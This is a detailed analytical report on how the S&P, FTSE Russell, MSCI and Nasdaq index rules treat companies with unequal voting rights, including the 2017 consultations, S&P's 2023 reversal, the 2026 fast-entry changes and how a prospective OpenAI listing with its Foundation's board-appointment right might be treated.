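FTSE Russell published more about its respondents than S&P or MSCI did. It proposed that public shareholders should hold a minimum percentage of a company's total votes. Its *Voting rights consultation* (2017) estimated that they held about 39% of the votes at Alphabet, 30% at Facebook, and none at Snap.

FTSE Russell (2017) released the results that July, and they show how far it followed its respondents' views. The percentages in every row except the first cover only respondents who wanted a minimum.

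| Question | Main answers | FTSE Russell's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Should there be a minimum? | 68% yes | Yes |
| How high should it be? | 55% chose 25% of votes, 23% chose 5% | More than 5% |
| What happens to a company that fails? | 31% would exclude only its non-voting securities, 29% all its securities; 21% would reduce the weight of all of them | Exclude all its securities |
| When should existing members have to comply? | 60% wanted a delay of three to seven years, 32% none | After five years |

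FTSE Russell rejected the most popular minimum, 25%. It found that supporters of 25% were mostly users of its UK indices, which already required a free float of at least 25%, and it thought that applying this threshold to voting rights worldwide would be too disruptive. It chose 5% instead, a plausible compromise given that only about 37% of all respondents wanted 25%, about 16% wanted 5%, and 32% did not endorse any minimum.

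To vote for a minimum in the first question, respondents had to agree both that voting rights matter and that an index provider should set a threshold. An investor that accepted the first claim but rejected the second, as BlackRock did, had to answer that it disagreed with FTSE Russell's analysis. The 68% therefore probably understates how many respondents disliked unequal votes, although it may fairly measure how many wanted FTSE Russell to act.

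Opponents argued that an index should reflect what investors can buy, and that strict rules might persuade technology companies to stay private. FTSE Russell answered that without a minimum for public voting rights, future technology companies would have little reason to offer the public votes. It argued that a low minimum would discourage companies from copying Snap's share structure without excluding Facebook and Alphabet. FTSE Russell said it would exclude all securities of a company that fell below the minimum, because companies could otherwise replace non-voting shares with shares that had a trivial number of votes.

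### MSCI's eighteen months

In June 2017, MSCI initially proposed excluding non-voting shares when a company's listed shares carried less than 25% of its votes (MSCI, 2017). This would have removed six stocks, together about 0.08% of the index, from the ACWI, MSCI's main global index. Most of the investors who responded were in favour, and many said that equal voting was part of what they meant by common equity, but a minority was strongly opposed.

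MSCI did not adopt the proposal. In November 2017 it widened the inquiry to all unequal voting structures and temporarily barred new companies with such structures from two of its indices. Hunnicutt (2017), in *MSCI blocks new stocks lacking voting rights from some indexes*, pointed out that a lasting ban would put MSCI at odds with its biggest client, BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager.

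MSCI's revised plan of January 2018 would have kept most companies with unequal votes but given them less weight. It was more consistent, because it treated a company with few public votes as a milder case of a company with none, but it was also far more disruptive. Of the 2,493 stocks in the ACWI, 12 would have left and 204, including Facebook and Alphabet, would have lost weight. Funds tracking the index would have had to replace about 4.2% of their holdings.

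On October 30, 2018, MSCI (2018) announced that it would leave its main indices unchanged and launch a separate series, with weights adjusted for voting power, for investors who wanted one. MSCI reported "overwhelming support" for one share, one vote but called the treatment of unequal votes in benchmarks "polarizing". Investors who supported the principle could still disagree about whether an index provider should enforce it.

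The outcome closely resembled what BlackRock had recommended that April, as IPE noted. It may reflect BlackRock's influence, or the large trading costs that the second proposal would have imposed on every fund that tracked the indices. Because the responses are confidential, outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

### Who should police voting rights

In its letter to MSCI, the Council of Institutional Investors (2018) argued that index providers already use judgment when they decide which companies to include and how much weight to give them, so ignoring voting rights is not neutral. In its view, founders have no incentive to offer votes to the public if an index treats Snap the same as a company with one vote per share. Norges Bank Investment Management argued in 2017 that company law gives shareholders votes because they have the strongest reasons to monitor a company, so shares with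 no control rights are better described as a hybrid than as ordinary equity.

The Council also thought nobody else was likely to impose a stricter standard. In 1990 a court had blocked the SEC's attempt, and American exchanges had declined investors' requests for one. Exchanges earn money from listings and compete for them, whereas an index provider can apply one rule to companies on every exchange and revise it quickly when companies find a way around it.

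The Investment Association, whose members manage more than £6.9 trillion from the UK, took a similar view. Ninian (2018), in *MSCI Consultation on the Treatment of Unequal Voting Structures*, wrote on its behalf that including companies with only non-voting shares would unfairly disadvantage people who use index-tracking funds. The association wanted MSCI to remove such companies rather than keep them at a much lower weight.

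BlackRock agreed that companies should have one vote per share, but argued in *Open Letter Regarding Consultation on the Treatment of Unequal Voting Structures* (Novick and Mehta, 2018) that policymakers should set the standard and that a broad index should represent the market as it is. If an index provider removes a large company or reduces its weight, savers in index funds miss part of its returns without having chosen to, and they pay for the trading. BlackRock estimated that MSCI's plan would force index funds to sell about $5 billion of Facebook shares over two days. Investors who cared strongly about votes could switch to an alternative index, as some already did to avoid tobacco companies.

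The disagreement between BlackRock and the Council depended heavily on whether policymakers would act. BlackRock conceded that exchanges might lower their standards to win listings, and proposed that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, agree on a global minimum standard. The Council replied in effect that IOSCO's guidance is not binding. The Council seems to have been right about this, at least in the United States, where the exchanges still let companies go public with non-voting shares. BlackRock's alternative index would also put little pressure on founders if most of the money kept following the main one. But neither point shows that savers in index funds should bear the cost of improving corporate governance.

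Companies and their lawyers objected to both the principle of equal votes and its enforcement. MSCI's *Should Equity Indexes Include Stocks of Companies with Share Classes Having Unequal Voting Rights?* (2018) states their case well. Investors can pay less for shares with limited votes, and some founders will accept the lower price in return for the freedom to pursue long-term projects. Newspaper owners have traditionally used unequal votes to protect editorial independence, which is perhaps the closest parallel to a nonprofit that wants to protect its mission.

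Hall and colleagues, who advise companies, added that exclusion could discourage founders from going public and deprive small investors of a share in some of the most innovative firms. In *Cleary Comments on MSCI's Consultation on the Treatment of Unequal Voting Structures*, Grabar, McLaughlin and Julson Barahona (2018) called one share, one vote "the wrong principle". They pointed out that many Latin American countries protect shareholders in other ways, and wanted MSCI to defer to the rules of each company's home country, as the SEC and American exchanges broadly do.

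The argument that a lower share price compensates investors for weaker voting rights is weak for index funds, which buy regardless of the discount. The argument that special shares protect long projects is also inconclusive. In its paper, MSCI notes that Amazon and Tesla sustained years of losses without special share classes. But a founder can reasonably doubt that public investors will always be so patient.

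### Control through the board alone

Most of the debate was about votes per share, but in its 2018 plan MSCI also had to decide how to treat companies whose share classes elect different directors. At Nike, for instance, the publicly traded Class B shares elected 25% of the board and the Class A shares elected the rest. MSCI proposed to ignore such "partial restrictions" and calculate Nike's voting power as if all its shareholders voted together.

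The Council objected that MSCI's exception would encourage companies to establish control "solely through the right to elect directors". It suggested measuring public voting power as the lower of the public's share of the general vote and the percentage of board seats for which public shareholders could vote on equal terms. At Larkfield, outside shareholders have 85% of the general vote, but the founder's separate class elects four of the seven directors. Under the Council's method, Larkfield's public voting power would be 43% rather than 85%. The Investment Association supported equal votes just as firmly as the Council but accepted the exception.

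OpenAI would have done badly under either version. MSCI proposed to count shares as having no votes if they could not vote on the same matters as another class, and to delete companies whose public shares had no voting power. MSCI's exception would not seem to apply if the Foundation appoints every director, because public shareholders would have no vote on the board. An OpenAI listing with the Foundation's right intact would therefore probably have been ineligible, even if public shareholders had a majority of the general vote. A company that let its public shareholders vote on a single director might have kept its full weight under MSCI's version, which would have given the Foundation a strong reason to give up one seat and hardly any reason to give up more.

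### The consultation of 2022 and the reversal of 2023

S&P reopened the question on October 25, 2022. In the consultation paper it observed that more than 90% of listed American companies had a single class, but that a growing number of new ones, especially in technology, had several. More multi-class companies were also adopting sunsets. Respondents had until December 15 to rank six options:

- keep the ban, including the exemption for existing members
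- extend it to every company whose only public shares are non-voting
- keep it but admit companies with a sunset of seven years or less
- keep it but admit companies whose classes have equal votes, such as Up-Cs
- exclude only companies whose sole public class is non-voting
- abolish it

The sunset option was close to a compromise the Council had proposed to MSCI in 2018. The Council had argued that the harm from unequal votes tends to appear some years after a listing, so a seven-year limit would give founders time to build the company and still make them accountable later. The equal-votes option would have fixed the Up-C problem without helping founders who wanted extra control. S&P therefore had at least two moderate ways to correct the 2017 rule.

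S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) announced that it was abolishing the ban. From April 17, 2023, multi-class companies could join the Composite 1500 if they met all the other criteria. Only tracking stocks, which follow the results of one part of a company, remained ineligible. S&P said that it reviews its methods "as markets and investor sentiment evolve" and had considered the feedback. It did not disclose how many people had responded or how they had ranked the options, or explain why it had rejected the compromises.

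The missing figures matter more than usual because respondents ranked the options. Suppose that 70 of 100 respondents want some restriction but divide evenly between the first five options, while the other 30 want none. Abolition comes top with 30 first places, against 14 for each of the other options, even though 70% of respondents wanted to keep some rule. S&P's committee was not bound by any count, and the actual responses may have looked nothing like this. But without the figures, the reversal is poor evidence that investors had changed their minds about unequal votes since 2017.

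When the Council of Institutional Investors complained, S&P told CIO, a magazine for institutional investors, that many companies had listed with several share classes since 2017, so excluding them "no longer served the index family's objective" (*CII Opposes Admitting Dual-Class Stock to S&P Indexes*). S&P also said it was inconsistent to keep Alphabet and Meta while rejecting newcomers with similar structures.

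The argument about new listings is stronger than the one about inconsistency. An index meant to reflect large American companies becomes less accurate as more of them stay outside it, and a rule intended to discourage multi-class listings had evidently not stopped them. S&P had created the inconsistency in 2017 by exempting existing members without a deadline. It could have removed the inconsistency by setting a deadline, although expelling Alphabet and Meta would have forced index funds to make enormous trades.

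Amy Borrus, by then the Council's executive director, said the group was "surprised and disappointed". According to Board Agenda, the Council wrote to S&P that it was disappointed by both the decision and the "opaque process". S&P replied, correctly, that it had consulted market participants. Its survey form had also offered redacted copies of non-confidential responses to anyone who asked. But S&P announced the result without numbers or detailed reasons, which left critics little to examine, so the complaint about the process seems fair even if abolishing the ban was right.

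Lawyers for companies approved of the 2023 change. In *S&P Dow Jones Reverses Course on Index Eligibility*, Bonnie, Golden and colleagues (2023) welcomed companies' freedom to choose a share structure without losing access to the index, and noted that S&P's ban had been stricter than other providers' rules.

### Who joined the S&P 500 afterwards

The reversal made companies eligible but did not admit any automatically. Analysts expected Blackstone, an investment firm worth about $100 billion at the time, to be the first large beneficiary. Its chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, called it the largest company outside the S&P 500. Schwarzman controlled a partnership whose preferred stock gave it 39.7% of the votes, although Blackstone did not strictly have two classes of common stock. CIO reported that this unusual structure had kept the company out. S&P's written test did not count preferred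 stock, so Blackstone's exclusion suggests that granting special voting rights through preferred stock did not guarantee eligibility.

Blackstone joined the S&P 500 in September 2023 together with Airbnb, whose founders hold shares with 20 votes each. Dell and Palantir followed in September 2024. The 2017 rule would have excluded Airbnb, Dell and Palantir because each had several classes of common stock. They still had to meet S&P's other criteria. Palantir is the most relevant to OpenAI. Its three founders hold a special class of stock that alone would have disqualified the company under the 2017 rule. The number of votes in that class adjusts to keep the founders' combined voting power just under 50%, even as they sell ordinary shares, provided they keep a minimum stake.

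## How today's index rules treat a company with special voting rights

Since S&P lifted its ban on multi-class companies in 2023, FTSE Russell appears to be the only major index provider whose main American indices require the public to hold a minimum share of the votes, set at 5%. A company whose founders hold a share with 50.1% of the votes can fall below that minimum, at least for a while. OpenAI would probably meet the minimum even if the OpenAI Foundation appointed the whole board. S&P's rules on profits and trading history, which apply no matter who controls a company, are likely to delay OpenAI more.

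### The criteria in force

The table gives the main conditions for a very large new listing as of early December 2026.

| | S&P 500 | Russell US indices | MSCI main indices | Nasdaq-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal share classes | Allowed, except tracking stocks | Allowed if the public has enough votes | Allowed, even if the public has no votes | Allowed |
| Minimum public votes | None | 5%, with a grace period | None | None known |
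| Minimum free float | 10% | 5%, with a grace period | 15%, lower for large companies | None that kept out SpaceX or Anthropic |
| Shortest wait after listing | 12 months | 5 trading days | 10 trading days | 15 trading days |
| Profit test | Yes | None | None | None |

The S&P 500 has the strictest conditions. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) requires a profit under standard American accounting rules both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. A company that lost $2 billion in each of three quarters and then earned $3 billion in the fourth would fail, because it would have lost $3 billion overall.

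Meeting every condition makes a company eligible but doesn't guarantee membership. A committee at S&P chooses the members, as S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) reminded respondents to a consultation in April. The committee could in principle pass over a company because of its governance. Nothing in the published criteria suggests that it would, but Blackstone's exclusion before 2023 went further than S&P's written test seemed to require. The committee may also admit an outside company that doesn't meet all the criteria if that company buys a member of the S&P Composite 1500 and pays partly in its own stock.

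FTSE Russell relies less on judgment. In *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell*, written for FTSE Russell, Yoshimoto and McCarthy explain that no committee decides which stocks join the Russell US indices and that companies don't need to be profitable.

MSCI has the most permissive rule on votes. In *Results of the Unequal Voting Structures Consultation* (2018), it confirmed that its main indices were open even to companies like Snap, whose public shares have no votes. Under MSCI's *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (2026), a new American listing could join after ten trading days if the company was worth at least about $26 billion and its free float at least about $13 billion (thresholds as of May 2026). A $1 trillion company with a 6% float would easily pass both thresholds, since its float would be worth $60 billion.

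The Nasdaq-100 consists of large non-financial companies listed on Nasdaq, so OpenAI could join only if it listed on Nasdaq rather than NYSE. Alphabet and Meta are members even though each has a class of shares with ten votes apiece. Nasdaq can now admit a new company after as few as 15 trading days, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that SpaceX and Anthropic benefited from the fast-track rules. A trust appoints most of Anthropic's directors, so a special appointment right evidently doesn't disqualify a company from this index.

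### What S&P refused to change

Index providers spent much of 2026 preparing for the very large listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell both changed their rules to admit such companies sooner (Business Standard, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*, 2026). MSCI had had a fast-entry rule since 2007 and did not change it.

S&P's April consultation proposed three changes to the criteria for the S&P 500 and its two sister indices:

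- cutting the wait after a listing from 12 months to six
- waiving the 10% minimum float for very large companies
- exempting very large companies from the profit test

The shorter wait would have roughly matched the usual lock-up, the period of about 180 days after an offering when insiders agree not to sell. On June 4 S&P rejected all three proposals. It concluded that size alone did not justify an exception and that the existing criteria covered the American market well. S&P did not report how many respondents supported each proposal, so the decision is weak evidence of what investors wanted.

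S&P relaxed the float rule for its broadest indices, including the S&P Total Market Index. A company with a float below 10% can now join if the float is worth at least a tenth of the total market value of the index's 100th-largest company. If the 100th-largest company were worth $150 billion, a float of $15 billion would be enough.

None of S&P's 2026 proposals concerned voting rights. Even if S&P had adopted all of them, a company with special rights would have gained the same benefit as an equally large company without such rights.

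### What FTSE Russell changed

In February 2026, FTSE Russell published its *Consultation for the Russell US Equity Indexes on the timing of IPOS*, which proposed adding very large listings after five trading days instead of at the next quarterly review. It also proposed waiving the 5% minimums for float and votes at very large companies, as long as the public's shares had some votes.

To count as very large, a company would have to offer shares worth more than the total market value of the 500th-largest American company, which was $14.1 billion in June 2025. No listing in the previous five years would have qualified. The closest was the carmaker Rivian, whose float was worth $14.3 billion when the threshold would have been about $16.5 billion.

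FTSE Russell reconsidered the voting minimum because of small floats, not because of founders' special rights. If a company sells 2% of its shares to the public and every share has one vote, the public has 2% of the votes, so the company falls below the minimum even though nobody has special rights. FTSE Russell assumed a 2% float for SpaceX, 6% for OpenAI and 7% for Anthropic.

A waiver for all very large companies would have helped founders with special rights too. FTSE Russell therefore also offered respondents a narrower option, which would excuse a company only if it fell short on both float and votes. FTSE Russell pointed out the odd result that a company with a 4% float and 3% of the votes in public hands could join, while one with a 6% float and the same 3% of the votes could not.

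Most respondents supported fast entry but disagreed about the minimums. Some opposed special treatment for larger companies, and many stressed that voting rights were important. FTSE Russell adopted fast entry on May 26 and found too little support for relaxing the minimums. Unlike in 2017, it published no percentages, so it is hard to say how divided the respondents were.

FTSE Russell's minimums for float and voting rights are still 5%, but a company can now join the index before it reaches them if lock-ups explain the shortfall and enough of the locked-up shares will become tradable within 12 months of its joining. These rules appear in the results notice, FTSE Russell's *Market Consultation* (2026), and the accompanying questions and answers, *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026). FTSE Russell's announcements of the decision seem to conflict, but both are roughly right. In a press release,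 FTSE Russell (2026) stated that listings below the float or voting minimum could remain eligible on certain conditions, while Yoshimoto and McCarthy wrote that the minimums had not changed.

FTSE Russell used SpaceX as its example. It expected the company to offer about $70 billion of shares at a value of $1.5 trillion, a float of 4.7%. The lock-ups lasted between 180 and 366 days. Even a 366-day lock-up ends before the 12-month deadline, because the 12 months start when the company joins the index, at least several days after the listing.

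Invesco describes the change as a waiver, and Morgan (2026), a portfolio manager at State Street, calls the new criteria more accommodating. Both descriptions fit a company whose early investors can't sell yet. The change helps a founder with special votes less, because those votes remain after the lock-ups end.

### How the 5% voting test works

FTSE Russell divides the votes attached to free-float shares by the company's total votes, including those of unlisted shares. Its *Minimum voting rights hurdle* (2023) gives the example of a company with 100 million listed shares carrying one vote each, 65% of them in the free float, and 300 million unlisted shares carrying ten votes each. The public has 65 million of the 3.1 billion votes, or about 2.1%, so the company is ineligible. If the unlisted shares had one vote each, the public would have about 16% and the company would pass.

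Suppose instead that OpenAI goes public with ordinary one-vote shares, a 6% float, and a special share that always carries 50.1% of the votes. OpenAI has not announced such a share, but Anthropic's founders have one. The ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%, so the public has 0.06 × 49.9%, or about 3%, of the votes. The company therefore fails, and would need a float of slightly more than 10% to pass.

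The same calculation works for special shares of other sizes.

| Votes carried by the special share | Public votes with a 6% float | Float needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5% |
| 50.1% | 3% | 10% |
| 75% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 50% |

A founder can therefore have a very secure majority and still pass FTSE Russell's 5% voting test if the public holds a reasonable number of ordinary shares. FTSE Russell noted in February that no very large company with any public votes was failing the test. The minimum mainly discourages companies from selling shares with few or no votes, which was its purpose in 2017.

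The grace period makes the test even easier to pass. If employees and early investors hold another 30% of the ordinary shares and can sell them after six months, the float rises from 6% to 36%. The public then has about 18% of the votes, even though the special share carries 50.1%. It is slightly unclear whether such a company qualifies for the grace period. FTSE Russell's question about it concerns companies that fall short "solely due to lock-ups", and this company falls short partly because of the special share. But FTSE Russell's answer requires only that the company exceed both minimums within 12 months.

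Anthropic's listing suggests that FTSE Russell takes the lenient view. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) gave Anthropic's expected float as 5% to 7% of its shares. With the founders holding 50.1% of the votes, the public would have had roughly 2.5% to 3.5% of the votes at first. FTSE Russell still gave notice that Anthropic could join the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, in December.

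A company that fails the voting test when it lists may have to wait until the following June for another chance. FTSE Russell also retests existing members every June, using data from the end of April, and removes those that fail. It has added a December review, but its earlier trial run of that review did not repeat the voting test. A member whose public votes fell below 5% in May could therefore keep its place for about a year. However, if a merger, spin-off or reorganisation deliberately gives one holder at least 95% of the votes, FTSE Russell would generally exclude the resulting company immediately.

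### A class that only appoints directors

The Foundation's right to appoint directors is different from a large block of votes. Suppose OpenAI has no 50.1% share, and the Foundation instead holds a special class that appoints every director and votes on nothing else. With a 6% float, the public would hold 6% of the general vote. On that count, OpenAI would pass the test on its first day, even though its public shareholders would elect no directors.

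The outcome depends on how FTSE Russell would count the Foundation's class. Neither its questions and answers nor its rulebook, *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026), covers a class that only appoints directors. The formula requires a number of votes for each share, and an appointment right doesn't naturally come with one. FTSE Russell could plausibly choose any of three methods:

- It could give the class no votes because it has no general vote. The public would have 6%.
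- It could count one vote per share. The public would still have almost exactly 6% if the class contained only a few shares.
- It could look at votes for directors alone. The public would have nothing, and OpenAI would fail however large its float became.

FTSE Russell's treatment of some British companies points towards the second method. A British company can have special shares whose extra votes apply to all matters only after a change of control. Until then, FTSE Russell generally counts each of these shares as having one vote. It seems willing to disregard even valuable powers if they don't extend to ordinary votes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the British shares' extra votes may never take full effect, while the Foundation can use its right at any time.

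Anthropic provides some further evidence, since FTSE Russell treated it as a candidate even though the class that appoints four of its seven directors has no general vote. However, Anthropic's public shareholders can at least vote for the other three directors, though the founders can outvote them.

OpenAI could also fail because FTSE Russell treats shares as non-voting if they provide only the minimum rights that the law requires. Delaware law gives even nominally non-voting stock a vote on some changes that would harm it, so a right to vote only on those changes would not count. If OpenAI's public shares also voted on mergers and most charter amendments, they would exceed the legal minimum and OpenAI would probably pass. If the Foundation also kept most of those decisions for itself, OpenAI would be much less likely to pass.

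Under this test, with a 6% float, a founder with 50.1% of the votes has to rely on the grace period, while a foundation that chooses the entire board probably doesn't. That fits poorly with a minimum meant to help shareholders hold companies to account. The Council of Institutional Investors warned MSCI about much the same gap in 2018.

### The MSCI indices that would penalise it

MSCI's optional vote-adjusted series does take account of who elects the directors. The current rules, in MSCI (2023), start from the ordinary weight based on free float and multiply it by a voting adjustment factor:

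Voting adjustment factor = public share of the votes ÷ public share of the company's value

The factor can't exceed 1, so a company gets no extra weight for giving the public extra votes. Poor liquidity and limits on foreign ownership can reduce the weight further, but neither is likely to matter much for a very large American company.

Larkfield's founder holds shares with ten votes each, so the outside shareholders have about 36% of the votes but, if all the shares have the same price, 85% of the company's value. The factor is 0.36 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.43, so Larkfield gets 43% of the weight it would have in MSCI's main indices.

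If a separate share carries 50.1% of the votes and no economic value, the factor is about 0.5 regardless of the float. Such a company, if worth $1 trillion with a 6% float, would count as $60 billion in the main indices and about $30 billion in the adjusted series.

MSCI also checks whether each class can elect directors. If the holders of a class can't vote for any director, MSCI counts their shares as having no votes. A company whose public shareholders have no votes gets a weight of zero, which removes it from the series. OpenAI would be excluded if the Foundation appointed every director, even if the public could vote on everything else.

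Read literally, the formula would require dividing by zero in this case. MSCI also assigns zero votes to a class that can't vote on general matters, so the Foundation's class would get zero too, making the total zero. But MSCI clearly intends to exclude companies that give their public shareholders no votes, so it would presumably exclude OpenAI anyway.

Letting public shareholders elect a few directors would not solve the problem. When a class elects only some of the directors, MSCI counts its shares as voting only if the class's share of the board is at least as large as its share of the votes or its share of the company's value, whichever is smaller. In the version of Larkfield where the founder's special class elects four of seven directors, the ordinary shares elect the other three, or 43% of the board. That is not enough, because they have practically all the general votes and all the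 economic value. On the same reading, OpenAI's ordinary shares could elect nine out of ten directors and still be counted as non-voting.

OpenAI's weight in the adjusted series would be zero unless the Foundation conceded the whole board, so the Foundation has no incentive to concede only a few seats. This is far stricter than MSCI's plan of January 2018, under which a single seat might have preserved OpenAI's full weight. The zero weight would affect only funds that have chosen the adjusted series.

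### What the rules would cost OpenAI

If OpenAI listed in June 2027 with the Foundation's right intact, it could probably join the Russell and MSCI indices within weeks, and the Nasdaq-100 if it listed on Nasdaq. Fast entry to the Russell indices requires a fully underwritten offering, in which banks guarantee the sale. If OpenAI chose a direct listing, where existing holders start trading their shares, it would have to wait for a quarterly review to join the Russell indices.

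OpenAI could not join the S&P 500 through the normal route before June 2028. The 10% minimum float is unlikely to delay it much beyond that, since most lock-ups would have ended by then, but the profit test could. Outsiders can't apply that test properly because OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, though a company that raised $122 billion in one round is presumably spending much more than it earns. Giving up the Foundation's right would not make OpenAI eligible any sooner.

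The Foundation's right is therefore more likely to keep OpenAI out of the Russell indices than out of the other main indices, and would do so only if FTSE Russell counts votes for directors separately. FTSE Russell's February figures allow a rough estimate of the initial loss of demand. Funds tracking its large American indices held about $2.3 trillion, and OpenAI would have made up 0.09% of the Russell 1000 with a 6% float. Those funds would have bought about $2.1 billion of OpenAI's shares, or 3.5% of a $60 billion offering. Losing these buyers would be inconvenient, but that seems a small drawback compared with control of the whole board.

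Exclusion would mean more lost demand for the stock as more shares became tradable. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and half its shares were tradable, the same funds would hold about $17 billion of its stock if it were included. Exclusion could then matter to employees and early investors hoping to sell, and they might press the Foundation to compromise.

FTSE Russell could still change the test before OpenAI lists. It reviews the 5% minimum and its definition every year and announces any change in March. Investors who object to the Foundation's right could ask it to measure the public's votes for directors, much as MSCI does in its adjusted series. FTSE Russell has little obvious reason to agree so soon after changing its rules to admit giant companies faster, although some of its clients showed in their February responses that they care about votes.

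Investors would have less leverage once OpenAI had joined the index. If FTSE Russell gave existing members five years to comply, as it did in 2017, a stricter test adopted after OpenAI's entry might not affect the company until the 2030s. Fast entry makes it more likely that a stricter test would come too late, because it cuts the wait between listing and index membership from as much as several months to about a week.

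## Statistical studies of index exclusion and unequal voting

An index provider's leverage over the OpenAI Foundation depends on how much exclusion from an index harms a company. The best test so far is S&P's ban on multi-class companies from July 2017 to April 2023, and most founders who wanted extra votes seem to have kept them anyway. The evidence from share prices is more mixed. Investors have tended to pay less for shares with weaker voting rights at older companies, but they have often paid more for young, founder-run companies.

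### Listings before, during and after the ban

In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counts the operating companies that went public in the United States each year with more than one class of shares.

| Year | Multi-class listings | All listings | Multi-class share | Share among technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 21 | 206 | 10% | 6% |
| 2015 | 22 | 118 | 19% | 37% |
| 2016 | 9 | 75 | 12% | 24% |
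| 2017 | 30 | 106 | 28% | 43% |
| 2018 | 27 | 134 | 20% | 36% |
| 2019 | 26 | 113 | 23% | 35% |
| 2020 | 33 | 165 | 20% | 41% |
| 2021 | 103 | 311 | 33% | 46% |
| 2022 | 8 | 38 | 21% | 50% |
| 2023 | 14 | 54 | 26% | 44% |
| 2024 | 16 | 72 | 22% | 43% |
| 2025 | 37 | 90 | 41% | 48% |

The multi-class share was about 13% in 2014–2016, 26% over the five full calendar years of the ban, and 33% in 2024–2025. If the ban had deterred many founders, the share should have fallen after 2017 and recovered after 2023. Technology companies account for much of the increase, but the share also rose among other companies, from about 10% to 18% between the first two periods.

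Winden (2024), in *Regulation by Indexation?*, calls S&P's ban a failure. Using lists kept by the Council of Institutional Investors, Winden counts more than 140 companies that went public with unequal voting rights after S&P announced the ban. Ritter's total is higher, at 197 for 2018–2022 alone, perhaps because it includes any company with two or more classes of shares.

Early evidence was more favorable to the rule. Hirst and Kastiel (2019), in *Corporate Governance by Index Exclusion*, compared listings before and after the 2017 announcements and concluded that exclusion had a "limited but non-zero" effect. They noted that no company since Snap had sold non-voting shares in its initial offering, and that a growing minority had adopted fixed-date sunsets. Ritter's figures also show a fall, from 28% in 2017 to 20% in 2018. But the share had been only 12% in 2016, so 2018 looks low mainly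 because 2017 was unusually high.

The spread of sunset clauses is also hard to attribute to S&P's ban. According to ISS Corporate Solutions' *Dual Class Share Structures*, the proportion of unequal-vote companies with a sunset clause rose from 30.9% in 2015 to 68.1% in 2022 among Russell 3000 companies outside the S&P 1500. But it also rose in the S&P 500, whose existing members were exempt from the ban, from 22.2% in 2015 to 47.1% in 2021. Most of these clauses had no definite trigger date or took effect more than seven years after the listing, which many institutional investors consider too late.

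### Why a before-and-after count is not enough

To measure the ban's effect, one would need to know how many multi-class companies would have listed without it. If their share would have reached 35% in 2018–2022 instead of the actual 26%, for example, the ban would have deterred about a quarter of the founders who wanted special votes, even though the share doubled while it was in force.

The share would probably have risen anyway. Aggarwal and Eldar attribute the growth in founder control to more plentiful private capital and to technology that reduced companies' need for outside money. A founder who can easily raise money privately can demand more votes when the company goes public. In one test, they examine the spread of cloud computing from 2006, which made software companies cheaper to start. Those companies became markedly more likely to list under founder control, a shift that began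 a decade before S&P's ban.

The counts also leave out companies that never listed. A founder who wanted both extra votes and a place in the S&P 500 might have stayed private, which would reduce the number of multi-class listings. FTSE Russell announced its 5% voting minimum in the same month as S&P's ban, so even a sharp break in 2017 would not show which rule caused it.

A better study would compare companies that had a realistic chance of joining an S&P index with similar companies that did not, for example because they were based abroad. If only the first group gave up special votes after 2017, the ban would be the likely reason. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The simple counts still make a very large effect unlikely, because other factors would have had to more than offset it.

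### What exclusion cost a company

An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return predicted from the rest of the market. Andrew Winden and Andrew Baker ran one on multi-class companies around S&P's announcement in July 2017. Winden reports that none of the price changes at the excluded companies were statistically significant. This does not show that the announcement had no effect, because the daily movements of a modest number of shares can easily hide a small loss.

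*Multi-Class Shares Around the World* (Kim, Matos and Xu, 2018) found a fall of about 1% at the few American companies that FTSE Russell's rule affected. The two results are compatible, because only FTSE Russell's rule threatened to expel existing members and so force index funds to sell. There appears to be no comparable study of S&P's reversal in April 2023. Such a study would have to allow for investors anticipating the result, because S&P had opened a consultation six months earlier.

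Joining the S&P 500 used to raise a company's share price noticeably. Greenwood and Sammon, in *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022), put the average gain at 3.4% in the 1980s, 7.6% in the 1990s and 0.8% in 2010–2020. The gain fell partly because more of the companies that join now move up from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, so funds that track that index sell their shares while S&P 500 funds buy them. A company shut out of both indices would miss the demand from both groups of funds, so 0.8% may understate its loss.

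Hirst and Kastiel give several reasons why even a real gain from inclusion would have little influence on a founder. The gain comes years after the listing and is uncertain even for an eligible company. Suppose a $10 billion company has an even chance of joining the index after five years, and joining would raise its share price by 0.8%. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected gain is worth about $25 million today. A founder with 15% of the shares would give up less than $4 million by keeping the special votes. Even with the 7.6% gain of the 1990s, the founder would lose about $35 million, which many founders would pay for control of a company that size.

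The founder also has what Hirst and Kastiel call a "free option" to list the company with special votes and abolish them only when it would otherwise qualify for the index. By then all shareholders bear the cost of exclusion in proportion to their stakes, but only the insiders get the benefits of control, so the founder may well keep the votes.

Fast entry has weakened the argument based on delay for the Russell indices, but the argument about who bears the cost still applies to OpenAI. If exclusion lowered the share price, the Foundation would keep full control while bearing roughly a fifth of the loss.

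### What investors pay for weak votes

Investors can also respond to weak voting rights by paying less for the shares. Most studies of this use Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. If two companies are otherwise alike and the multi-class one has a lower q, investors are paying less for each dollar of its assets.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) built the first comprehensive dataset on American multi-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and a claim to about 40% of the profits. A company's value tended to rise with the insiders' economic stake and fall with their share of the votes. But companies choose their share structures, and those that choose special votes may differ in other ways that affect their value.

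The researchers tried to correct for this by using facts from the time of listing, such as whether the company was named after a person. The effect of votes then almost disappeared, while the effect of the economic stake generally remained. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, doubt that the correction works, since the use of a founder's name can itself be linked to a company's value. They still find it notable that only the result for economic stakes held under all the methods. This result suggests that investors may worry less about a controller with many votes than about one with little money at risk.

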